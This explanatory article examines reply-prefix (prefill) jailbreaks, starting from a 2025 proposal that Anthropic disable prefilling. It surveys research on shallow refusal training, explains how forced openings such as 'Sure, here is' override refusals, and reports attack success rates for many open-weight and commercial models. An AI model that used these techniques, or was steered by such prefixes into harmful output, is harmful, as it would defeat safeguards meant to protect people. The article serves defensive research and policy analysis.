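# Restricting developer control over model reply prefixes as a jailbreak defence

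## What a reply prefix is, and the proposal to forbid it

A reply prefix is text that someone other than the model puts at the start of a language model's reply. The model then continues from the last word as though it had written the prefix itself. Some companies that sell access to models have let developers add prefixes, mostly because they are an easy way to control the format of an answer. Prefixes can also get around a safeguard, because a model that would otherwise decline a harmful request will sometimes comply when its reply already begins with "Sure, here is".

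In early 2025 an employee of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed that its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, switch the feature off. The proposal is only a few lines long, but it depends on several claims about how models behave, what attackers do and what other companies will do. Understanding these claims requires knowing how a chat model produces text.

### How a chat model writes a reply

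A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a special token that ends its turn or the reply reaches a length limit.

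The probability of a whole reply, with tokens y₁ to yₙ, to a conversation x is therefore a product:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor in the formula depends on all the preceding text, including any part of the reply that already exists, regardless of who wrote it. If a developer supplies the first k tokens, the first k factors drop out and the model starts generating at token k + 1. The developer can therefore begin the reply with an opening to which the model itself would have assigned a probability of one in a million.

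A chat is also one long sequence of tokens. A fixed layout called the chat template joins the messages and puts markers around each one to show its role. The roles are usually "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person asking, and "assistant" for the model. After the last user message, the template adds the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model generates from there.

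Developers could see this layout in Anthropic's older interface, where they sent a single string with the labels "Human" and "Assistant" introducing the turns. The newer interface, which replaced it, takes a list of messages, each with a role and content. Anthropic's guide to switching to the newer interface gave the same example in both forms, under the heading "Putting words in Claude's mouth". The assistant's turn already contained "Hello, my name is", and the model's output began with "Claude".

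Developers reach a commercial model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send requests to the provider's servers. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's API is stateless by default, so each request has to contain the full conversation so far, including the model's earlier replies. (A feature in beta testing can hold a conversation on the server for a few minutes.) The model's record of its earlier replies is therefore normally whatever copy the developer sends. Someone using an ordinary chat app doesn't control that copy, because the app writes the request and the person supplies only the user messages.

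### Partial-turn prefill

A partial-turn prefill is an unfinished reply that a developer supplies through the API and that the model continues from its last word. "Prefilling" on its own refers to this technique. In Anthropic's API, a developer prefills by ending the message list with an assistant message. The list ordinarily ends with a user message, which the template closes before opening a new turn for the model. When the list ends with an assistant message, the template leaves that turn open, and the model continues it.

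The standard harmless use involves JSON, a text format for structured data in which an object begins with a brace. In the example from Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, the user message contains a product description of a small smart-home controller, and the developer wants the details as JSON. Chat models like to start with a courtesy ("Here is the information you asked for"), and a program that expects JSON will fail on it. The developer therefore adds an assistant message that consists of one character, an opening brace:

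`{`

The model continues with the fields:

`"name": "SmartHome Mini", "size": "5 inches wide", "price": "$49.99", "colors": [ "black", "white" ] }`

The API returns only the continuation, so the developer's code has to put the brace back at the front before it reads the result.

One character is enough here because, in the text models learn from, an opening brace at the start of a JSON object is usually followed by a quotation mark and a field name, and almost never by a polite sentence. The brace doesn't guarantee what comes after it, since the model still generates every later token. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended the technique to developers for this and a few other purposes, when all the company's models still accepted it.

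A prefix written to get past a refusal goes in the same request field as any other prefix. In both cases, the provider's server receives a request that ends with an assistant message.

### What people confuse it with

A full-turn prefill is a complete earlier reply that the developer wrote and that appears in the conversation history as if the model had said it. A stateless API makes this easy, and Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. Developers have ordinary reasons to write them, such as showing the model a few worked examples of the answers they want. But the model does not continue such a message. The template closes it, another user message follows, and then comes a new reply that the model generates itself, starting with the first token. Anthropic's documentation makes the same distinction, counting an assistant message as a prefill only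 if it comes last.

Other writers use "prefilling" more broadly. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues ask whether models can tell that someone has inserted or edited their earlier messages, and they call this prefilling too. That is reasonable for their purpose, since reply prefixes and altered earlier messages both attribute text to the model that it didn't write. But the broader usage causes confusion about which API feature to remove, because a provider can block one technique without blocking the other.

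Asking for a particular opening is also different from setting a prefix. A developer can write in the system prompt that the reply should contain only a letter, or should begin with a given phrase. In the notation above, this request is part of x, the conversation, while a prefix is part of y, the reply. The model may follow the request, follow it loosely or decline. Anthropic points out that an instruction in the system prompt, unlike a prefill, does not guarantee how the response starts, and advises developers to have their code check the text. In Anthropic's example, the developer instructs the model to answer a multiple-choice question with only the letter, and the code raises an error if the reply is anything other than A, B or C. An attacker can also ask the model to begin with "Sure, here is", which requires no special API feature.

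Engineers who run models also use "prefill" to mean the first of two stages in answering any request. In this stage, the model processes all the input tokens together and stores intermediate results. In the second stage, decoding, it reuses those results to generate the reply one token at a time. Every request goes through the prefill stage, whether or not it contains a reply prefix, and nobody proposes to remove it. In articles about inference speed or hardware, "prefill" almost always refers to this stage.

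### Refusals and attacks on them

Providers use refusal training to make their models decline harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or its provider's other safeguards should prevent. Reply prefixes are one of many families of jailbreaks. Others place the harmful request in a story or build up to it gradually over a long conversation.

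Researchers compare jailbreaks by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which the attack gets an answer that a judge rates as harmful. The judge may be a person or another model. ASRs from different studies are hard to compare because a stricter judge or a harder set of requests lowers the rate.

Much of this research uses open-weight models, whose makers publish the parameters. Anyone with the hardware can run such a model and control every token of its output, including the start of the reply, without anyone's permission. *Don't Blame the Model*, an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, describes prefilling as inherent to how language models work and criticizes commercial APIs for withholding it. A company that hosts an open-weight model can refuse prefixes on its own servers, but it cannot stop a user from running another copy elsewhere. A ban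 is therefore enforceable mainly for models whose parameters stay private.

### The 2025 proposal

In *evhub's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Evan Hubinger, who works on stress-testing alignment at Anthropic, asked readers what the company should do differently. Many of the answers were sweeping, such as backing AI regulation, no longer advancing the frontier of capabilities, and preparing a plan for a pause. The proposal to forbid reply prefixes came from Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who made what he called a small and concrete suggestion, to "disable prefilling in the Anthropic API".

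Sanders argued that prefilling was a known way to jailbreak models and that, as far as Sanders knew, no model defended against it perfectly, including Claude. Sanders wrote that OpenAI already disabled it for safety, "despite knowing that customers love the better steerability it offers". If the other major providers did the same, Sanders thought, the industry might settle into a "race to top" equilibrium, but each provider that still allowed prefilling would make it more likely that everyone gave up and served models in less safe configurations. Sanders presented this as a personal opinion and, when some readers voted to disagree, added a line asking them why and offering to change position.

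Readers did not all have the same feature in mind. A former OpenAI safety researcher who posts as sjadler explained the term to others in the thread as fabricating a conversational history. On this account, a model that appears to have broken a policy in its first two turns is more likely to break it in the third. That describes a full-turn prefill. Sanders replied that this was mostly right but that the proposal concerned more than an invented response, "which OpenAI also allows". Sanders meant a partly complete response that the model tries to continue, and illustrated this with a repugnant sentence that stopped at the word "because".

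The correction narrows the proposal considerably. OpenAI, which Sanders held up as the example, blocked partial-turn prefills but accepted full-turn ones, so following its example would still let developers invent whole replies. Abhinav Pola, another participant in evhub's thread, reported a test in which a Claude model received up to a hundred invented turns, and cited it as a reason to deprecate prefilling. But disabling prefilling in Sanders's sense would not have prevented that test.

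Read with the clarification, the argument needs five premises. Sanders stated some of them and left others implicit.

1. Prefixes defeat refusals. A model has to give harmful answers with a prefix that it would withhold from the same request without one, and it has to do so often enough to matter. Sanders claimed only that no model's defence was perfect, which is a weaker statement.

2. Removing prefixes lowers harm. The relevant quantity is marginal harm, the harm that occurs with the feature available minus the harm that would occur without it. An ASR measures what happens when a tester uses a prefix, and says nothing about what an attacker would do on finding the feature gone.

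3. No other defence does as well. A provider might keep the feature and train the model to recover from a bad opening, or use a safety classifier, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks prohibited content. Sanders did not compare these options with removal, but if one of them stopped the same attacks and left the feature in place, there would be little reason to prefer a ban.

4. The cost is bearable. Sanders granted that customers value prefilling. How much they lose depends partly on substitutes such as structured outputs, an API feature that forces a reply to follow a schema, for example a given JSON format.

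5. Other providers' choices matter. Sanders addressed Anthropic, but the hoped-for result was a norm among all the major providers, and the warning about holdouts assumes that one company's decision changes what the rest do.

Sanders acknowledged the proposal's weak point in advance and was "very open" to the counterargument that prefilling adds little to the harm people can already do with other jailbreaks. Prefixes could defeat refusals nearly every time, and removing them could still prevent very little harm if attackers have another method that works about as well. Anthropic has since stopped accepting prefills on its newer models, a change Sanders welcomed, but that decision does not show how much harm the measure prevents.

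## Why a forced opening weakens refusal

A model that declines a harmful request nearly always does so in its first few words. For such requests, refusal training has moved most of the probability in P(y₁ | x), the distribution of the reply's first token, onto openings such as "I cannot". With a prefix of k tokens, ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, the model's own first token comes from a different distribution:

P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

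In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) define the attack as follows. The request and the model's parameters are unchanged, but the reply is already past the position where refusal was most likely, and the text so far reads as agreement. The model can still refuse, for example by breaking off and writing that it cannot help after all. Whether it does depends on how much refusal training changed its predictions at later positions.

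### The shallow-alignment account

The best-known explanation is that refusal training changes very little about how a model writes a reply after the first few tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called this "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They worked with Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, small open-weight models from Meta and Google. Each exists as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and as an aligned model, which has also had refusal training.

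On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, the aligned Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base Llama model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When researchers forced its replies to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%. The same prefix cut the base Gemma model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model with no refusal training can therefore look almost as safe as a trained one if it is made to open with a refusal, so training could make a model look safe by teaching it only the opening.

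To find out whether it had, Qi and colleagues compared the two versions of each model at every position in a harmful answer. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, write an answer to each instruction. They gave both versions the same text up to position t and measured how far apart their predictions for the next token were, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(t) = Σᵥ P_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) × log [P_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

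The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when both models make the same prediction. Suppose there are only two options, refusing and complying, and the aligned model gives refusal a probability of 0.98 while the base model gives it 0.10. The divergence is then about 2.2 (with natural logarithms).

In both families, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. Deep into a harmful answer, the aligned model's predictions were much like the base model's.

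With no prefix, the aligned Llama model almost never gave a harmful answer. When the researchers started its reply with the first 5 tokens of the harmful text, the ASR was 42.1%. It rose to 51.5% with 10 tokens, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, as the account predicts. But the ASR levelled off well below 100%, so "a few tokens deep" is an approximation, at least for this model.

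Training can prevent harmful answers by changing only how replies begin. The probability of a whole harmful answer h to a prompt x is P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁). Training can push this product to zero by pushing the first factor to zero, even if the second stays at 1. The usual procedure doesn't penalize this. People who write example replies don't write ones that begin a bomb recipe and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on replies it generated itself, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a bad opening from which it could learn to recover. Qi and colleagues also found that further training on such recoveries made the attack much less effective, which is better evidence of a cause than the divergence curve alone.

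### A toy example

A small calculation shows why the later positions matter so much. Suppose a model refuses at the first token with probability 0.98. If it gets past that token, it turns back to a refusal with probability r at each token that follows. The chance that it refuses somewhere in the next 50 tokens is

1 − (1 − r)⁵⁰

which is about 39% for r = 0.01 and about 92% for r = 0.05. A prefix puts the model past the first token every time, whereas without one this happens in only 2% of replies.

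| Chance of turning back at each token (r) | Refusal within 50 tokens, once past the first | No refusal, without a prefix | No refusal, with a prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 39% | 1.2% | 61% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 0.15% | 8% |

A provider that tested only ordinary requests would have trouble telling these models apart. On 330 harmful requests, the model with r = 0.01 would fail to refuse about four times, and the model with r = 0.05 probably once or not at all. Raising the first-token refusal rate from 0.98 to 0.999 would improve the third column but would not change the last one.

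The example overstates the model's safety in one respect, because it counts a refusal at token 45 as a success even if the first 44 tokens contained the harmful information. It also assumes that r stays constant, which later evidence makes doubtful.

### Where in the reply refusal fails

The divergence curve shows where two models differ, but not what happens inside a model when a prefix takes effect. Kwon (2026) investigated this in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, using the prefix "Sure, here is" on four open-weight models from the Qwen, SmolLM and Phi families with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The smallest Qwen model refused every harmful request without the prefix and 3% of them with it.

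Kwon tested whether the prefix stops the model from registering that a request is harmful. As a network processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. Kwon trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and it did so almost perfectly. On the requests that the models answered because of the prefix, the probe's average score was between 0.91 and 0.98 out of 1, about as high as on the requests that they refused. Harmless requests scored 0.12 or less.

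Part of this result follows from the architecture. These networks process text from left to right, so the reply cannot change the hidden states computed for the prompt. The empirical finding is that those states contained a strong harm signal and the model complied anyway.

Kwon then tried to restore refusal by adding the harm signal to the hidden states at different points in the prefix and the next 18 tokens. Adding the signal throughout restored refusal in 41% of cases, and adding it only in the first half restored 42%. Adding it only in the second half restored 6%, even at double strength, and adding it only at the token where the reply begins restored 9%. The "first half" in the title therefore refers to the response, not the network's layers. A second method, which copied over the difference between the model's internal state when refusing and when complying, restored refusal in 74%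 of cases, while a random change of the same size restored none.

Kwon found no comparable weak point inside the network. Refusal never dropped when Kwon disabled each of the Qwen model's 336 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, one at a time. Disabling all the heads in a middle layer did not remove refusal either, and heavier damage made the model produce gibberish. Refusal in this model seems to be spread widely across the network but to depend on a short stretch of text.

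The most informative experiment blocked attention from the early part of the reply back to the prefix, which raised refusal from 3% to 24%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, as a control, resulted in 1% refusal. Kwon repeated the experiment on the base version of the model, which had no refusal training for the prefix to override. Blocking attention to the prefix reduced the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%, and the control again had no effect. The prefix therefore seems to work mainly through the ordinary process by which a model continues any text, and much less by switching off a safety mechanism.

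Kwon recommends that a monitor read the prompt instead of relying on how the reply begins, because a prefix cannot affect the hidden states that carry the harm signal. In Kwon's main test, such a monitor caught every harmful request and flagged no harmless ones, but this result overstates its reliability. The probe was trained on one benchmark's style of request, and its average score fell to 0.49 on harmful requests worded differently. Training it on a wider mix raised false alarms on harmless requests that sound dangerous from 12% to 64%. Jailbreaks that rewrite the prompt can also change what the monitor reads. Kwon acknowledges that placing a safety classifier on the prompt is already normal practice, and the study mainly explains why a prefix can't bypass one.

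It is uncertain how far the results extend to large commercial models. The prefix still cut refusals from 100% to 15% on a 14-billion-parameter Phi model. It was less effective on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where 24% of refusals remained, and blocking attention did not clearly restore the rest.

### Consistency, signals and directions

If a prefix works through ordinary continuation, shallow training may be only part of the explanation. *Jailbroken* (2023) attributed many jailbreaks to competing objectives, meaning conflicts between a model's capabilities and its safety goals. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a more specific version of this explanation. They argue that refusal training is shallow because of autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue a text in the direction it has already taken.

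A model learns less from tokens it already predicts well. In standard training on example replies, each token's score is pushed up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that token. Once a reply has begun "I cannot", even a base model can guess much of the rest. A token with p = 0.99 gets only a fiftieth of the push of a token with p = 0.5, so learning concentrates on the opening. The formal proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain, which is an idealized case. In the two Llama base models measured, the probabilities rose steeply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that learning also concentrates on the opening because early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive corrections from many parts of the reply.

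Lyu and colleagues also tested whether harmful text can redirect a reply at any point, not only at the start, as it should if consistency is what matters. They cut off a refusal at a random position, added a short harmful passage and had the model continue. The ASR was above 75% on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it, even though the replies had begun with a proper refusal. This result is compatible with the shallow account, which holds that an aligned model behaves much like a base model once the opening is over. It casts more doubt on the hope that deeper training from the start of the reply will be enough. Against a model with that training, ordinary 25-token prefixes succeeded 3.8% of the time, but the same passages succeeded 18.4% of the time when placed after a partial refusal. Through an API, an attacker would submit the refusal and the added passage as one long reply prefix, so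 both attacks need the same feature.

In the toy example, consistency means that r, the chance of refusal at each token, shrinks as compliant text accumulates. If r starts at 0.05 and halves every ten tokens, the chance of a refusal within 50 tokens is about 52%, compared with 92% if r stays at 0.05.

*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) provides some direct evidence of such a decline. It mapped hidden states to the words they made most likely and tracked two groups: words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and words of harm, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both signals weakened over the course of the prefix. By the end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level typical of harmless conversations, while the harm signal was still detectable. In failed attacks, the refusal signal recovered more strongly during the reply, which is roughly the internal pattern we would expect from a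 higher r.

This kind of measurement needs some caution because the hidden state at a token partly reflects the token itself. Kwon found that an irrelevant opening, "Here's a fun fact:", lowered a similar reading even further than "Sure, here is" did. An intervention by Yang and colleagues provides better evidence. Restoring the lost refusal signal stopped nearly all attacks with short prefixes on four models. Changes in random directions did much less on three of them, but worked about as well on the fourth, Gemma 4.

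Other researchers have linked the competition between continuing and refusing to particular attention heads. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied an attack similar to the prefix attack, which moves a phrase that invites continuation from inside the user's message to just after it. They found that some heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat supported refusal and others supported continuation. The attack's ASR on one benchmark was 16%. Amplifying three of the refusal heads fivefold cut it to 4.4%, and amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also describes safety in Llama-2 as concentrated in a few heads.

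This seems to contradict Kwon, who found no head that refusal depended on, but the experiments differ. Kwon disabled heads one at a time, in a smaller model from another family, and checked whether ordinary refusals survived. Deng and colleagues changed heads during an attack, when refusal and compliance were closer to balance. A head could change the outcome of an attack without being necessary for ordinary refusals. Differences between the models may also explain the conflicting results.

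Researchers also debate whether refusal corresponds to a single direction in the space of hidden states. Earlier work had found one direction whose removal disabled refusal in ordinary chat models. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) instead found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal. These results complicate attempts to repair refusal by adjusting one direction. They don't count against the shallow account, which is about where in a reply refusal happens, because a mechanism with several dimensions can still act on the first few tokens.

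### Models that reason before replying

The research described so far mostly concerns models that answer immediately. Many recent models reason in writing first, which gives them more than one chance to refuse.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for the point at which refusal or compliance becomes fixed in four open-weight models. They generated several passages of reasoning for each request and several answers for each passage. Fixing the reasoning made the outcome much more predictable, so the outcome was not settled before the reasoning began. For two of the models, they then traced when the outcome became fixed, using requests on which different reasoning led to different outcomes. In a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, the first sentence of reasoning often settled the outcome. Two opening sentences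 with almost the same meaning produced average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. This is shallow alignment at the start of the reasoning instead of the start of the answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome took shape more gradually.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that turning on a model's reasoning can make it less safe, and that training models to make a safety decision before they reason helps. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that the refusal signal weakens as reasoning grows longer.

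Training can, however, change the divergence pattern behind the term "shallow alignment". *SAVeR²* (2026) repeats the KL comparison on a model trained to reason about safety and finds that divergence on harmful requests stays high at later tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which still describes current models as shallowly aligned, trains a model to write an assessment before it replies. The divergence then spreads across the assessment and peaks near the token that records the decision. Overwriting that decision could make the reply safer or less safe, so text supplied by someone else can still affect safety if it is inserted at that point.

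Struppek and colleagues compared prefixes placed at the start of a model's reasoning with prefixes placed at the start of its final answer. When the prefix started the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and several other models often wrote harmful material there and then refused in the final answer, which is little protection if the user can read both. GPT-OSS-120B resisted better. With the prefix in its reasoning, only 25% of requests produced a harmful reply for at least one of the 23 kinds of prefix tested. That figure was at least 99% when the prefix started the final answer and no reasoning came before it.

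## How often prefix attacks succeed

Published success rates for prefix attacks run from 0.5% to 100%, and a single model can have rates near both ends of that range. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B has a rate of 3.3% in TrendAI's *Sockpuppeting*, a 2026 test from the security company Trend Micro, and 98% in the study by Struppek and colleagues. Both figures could be accurate, because the two teams sent different requests and counted successes differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for reasons like these, comparisons of attack success rates often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them.

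Vega and colleagues showed in 2023 that simple prefixes could jailbreak early open-weight models, and in 2024 Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion jailbroke all the Claude models of the time with methods that included prefixes. Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, later found that starting the model's output with a short, readable piece of text was especially effective. More recent studies give a better idea of how often prefix attacks succeed.

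### Open-weight models

Struppek and colleagues ran the largest study, testing 50 open-weight models. Their main benchmark, ClearHarm, has 179 plainly harmful requests, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They prepared five versions of each of 23 prefix types, or 115 prefixes per request. A model modified not to refuse wrote most of the prefixes to fit each request.

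Two judge models then read each answer without seeing the prefix. One scored how much the answer would help someone do harm, from 0 to 5, and the other labelled it harmful or not. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least 4 and was labelled harmful.

The researchers also sent every request 115 times with no prefix, and sorted these replies into 23 groups of five to match the prefix test. This allows two fair comparisons. The first is between the most successful type of prefix and the most successful group of five plain attempts, counting a success if any of the five worked. The second is between all 115 attempts with a prefix and all 115 without, counting a success if any of them worked. The table shows results for seven of the models.

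| Model | Best group of 5, no prefix | Best prefix type, 5 versions | Any of 115, no prefix | Any of 115 prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32% | 0.6% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 6% | 87% | 7% | 97% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8% | 92% | 9% | 100% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 74% | 16% | 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 15% | 91% | 30% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528 version) | 54% | 96% | 83% | 99% |
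| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 67% | 93% | 93% | 98% |

Prefixes greatly increased attack success against models that otherwise refused reliably. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking answered 9% of the requests when each was asked 115 times without a prefix, and all of them when the attacker could try every prefix. Llama-3.1-8B already answered almost all requests if asked often enough, so prefixes mostly reduced the number of attempts needed.

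Larger models were no more resistant. Llama 3 chat models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters all had attack success rates of 97% or 98% when an attack counted as successful if any of the 115 prefixes worked.

Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant model in the table, partly because the general-purpose prefixes were poorly suited to it. When the researchers wrote a prefix that imitated how the model reasons about whether a request is harmful, the success rate rose to 55%, from 32% for the most effective general-purpose type. Cutting the reasoning short after the new prefix raised the rate to 84%.

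*Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) tested how well an unskilled attacker would do with very few attempts. It used the first 100 requests from AdvBench, an older benchmark of harmful instructions, and three versions of the standard "Sure, here is" opening that differed mainly in formatting. A request counted as answered if Gemma-3-27B, the model used as judge, found that any of the three versions had worked. Gemma-7B answered 22% of the requests, Llama-3.1-8B 90% and Qwen3-8B 99%. Without an attack, each model refused more than 93%.

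Trying several versions of the prefix raised the success rate most on Qwen, where the standard version worked on 61% of requests and one reformatted version alone worked on 98%. Combining all three versions raised the rate from about 75% to 90% on Llama and added almost nothing on Gemma. Gemma often followed the prefix for a line or two and then refused. Deeper refusal training tries to teach this kind of recovery.

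The three-prefix experiment took about seven hours on a data-centre graphics processor. The researchers developed a hybrid attack that uses access to a model's parameters to optimise the start of the reply, but on Llama and Qwen it did worse than the best simple prefix.

### Models behind an API

Results from open-weight models are weak evidence of how well a company's own safeguards work. In *Prefill-Based Jailbreak* (2025), Li, Hu and colleagues used all 520 AdvBench requests to attack six models that accepted prefixes through an API. The static version of the attack used the same prefix for every request. In the adaptive version, a second language model read the target's reply, rewrote the prefix and tried again until a judge model reported success or the attempts ran out.

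They also ran ReNeLLM, an existing jailbreak that rewrites the request and places it in an invented scenario. It changes only the prompt, so it works on an API that forbids prefixes. The rates below come from a judge model.

| Model | Static prefix | Adaptive prefix | ReNeLLM, no prefix | ReNeLLM with adaptive prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.0% | 99.2% | 89.6% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 57.1% | 99.6% | 81.5% | 99.7% |
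| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.7% | 87.8% | 76.4% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental | 36.5% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 93.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.1% | 22.7% | 37.7% | 76.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 12.2% | 63.7% | 85.8% |

The Claude results matter most for Sanders's proposal. Prefixes alone did poorly on both Claude models, and rewriting the prompt did much better. But adding even the static prefix to ReNeLLM, a prompt-rewriting attack, raised its success rate from 38% to 73% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 64% to 74% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The adaptive prefix raised it further, though some of that gain may come from the extra attempts.

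The low Claude rates may be due to a separate filter rather than the models' own training. Li and colleagues noticed that Claude's replies to adaptive prefixes often stopped after a few words, and suspected that a filter was cutting them off. If so, the figures measure the model and the filter together, and a prefix might succeed more often against the model alone.

TrendAI tested newer commercial models and some open-weight ones. It used 14 variants of the attack, with requests to write malicious code and to reveal a hidden system prompt. It reports 420 attempts per model.

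| Model | Successes in 420 attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 15.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 35 | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14 | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13 | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-instruct | 3 | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus, DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | Blocked by the API |

The write-up refers to 11 models but gives results for ten. Testing 14 variants with 30 prompts for each of two kinds of request would take 840 attempts, twice the number reported. The write-up also doesn't identify who or what judged the answers. One published success is a one-line demonstration of a common web vulnerability, and a model might well supply that if asked directly.

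The three 0% success rates result from API restrictions. TrendAI tested DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B through Amazon's Bedrock service, which rejects any request that ends with an assistant message. Struppek and colleagues ran models of the same names on their own hardware and got success rates of 99% and 98%.

### Accepting a prefix without continuing it

TrendAI's results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini need a closer look, because it lists both among the models that accepted a prefill, while its own overview of providers marks OpenAI's API as blocking prefilling. The overview also quotes an OpenAI engineer who told a developer that the company had no plans to allow prefilling because "it gets around some of our policy/safety training". Sanders had written that OpenAI disables prefilling, and Li and colleagues excluded GPT-4o because the model doesn't support it.

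However, TrendAI accessed both models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, using a proxy, rather than through OpenAI. This route accepted requests that ended with an assistant message.

A server that accepts a request ending in an assistant message may have the model continue that message (partial-turn prefill) or treat it as finished and have the model start a new reply (full-turn prefill, which Sanders said OpenAI allows). Neither produces an error, so a tester who checks only whether the API accepts the message cannot tell which occurred.

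One of TrendAI's GPT-4o examples suggests full-turn prefill. The injected text began a JSON object, named a field and stopped just after the opening quotation mark of the field's value. A continuation would have filled in that value, but GPT-4o's output started with a new opening brace and a different field name, as a fresh reply would.

This is not conclusive, because a model can abandon a prefix and start again, and TrendAI notes that models on Azure "may backtrack". Azure might also handle messages differently from OpenAI's own API. But a fresh reply is the more likely explanation, because it fits both the example and Sanders's account of OpenAI's policy.

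A developer could test whether the API continues the turn by sending a harmless prefix that stops in the middle of a word, such as "The capital of France is Par". The output should begin with "is" if the API continues the turn, and will probably begin with a new sentence if the API has closed it. TrendAI doesn't describe such a test.

The attack success rates of 1.4% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini are not evidence that the models resist reply prefixes if they never continued the injected text. TrendAI credits GPT-4o-mini's low rate to safety training strong enough to override the prefix in most cases, but the injected text may never have functioned as a prefix. Both successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini used a variant in which the user's message asked the model to repeat a text, and that request might have worked without an injected reply.

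The distinction also affects how to interpret the results for models that did continue their prefixes. TrendAI's most successful variants invented an exchange in which the model had agreed to help, then added a prefix. They combined full-turn and partial-turn prefill, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The 15.7% success rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash covers the combined set of techniques.

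Inserted text can be much more effective when it is left unfinished. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026) reports that inserting malicious reasoning alone succeeded about 0% of the time. In its example, DeepSeek V4 Flash refused to write a phishing email after such reasoning, but wrote one when an unfinished, agreeable opening followed the same reasoning.

### Why the rates differ so much

Reported success rates can vary widely even for the same attack on the same model. GCG, a well-known jailbreak, uses a model's parameters to find a string of text that makes the model comply when added to the prompt. Published results for GCG against Llama-2-7B on AdvBench, collected by Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, ranged from 24% to 88%. Studies of prefixes also differ in the models, requests and prefixes they use.

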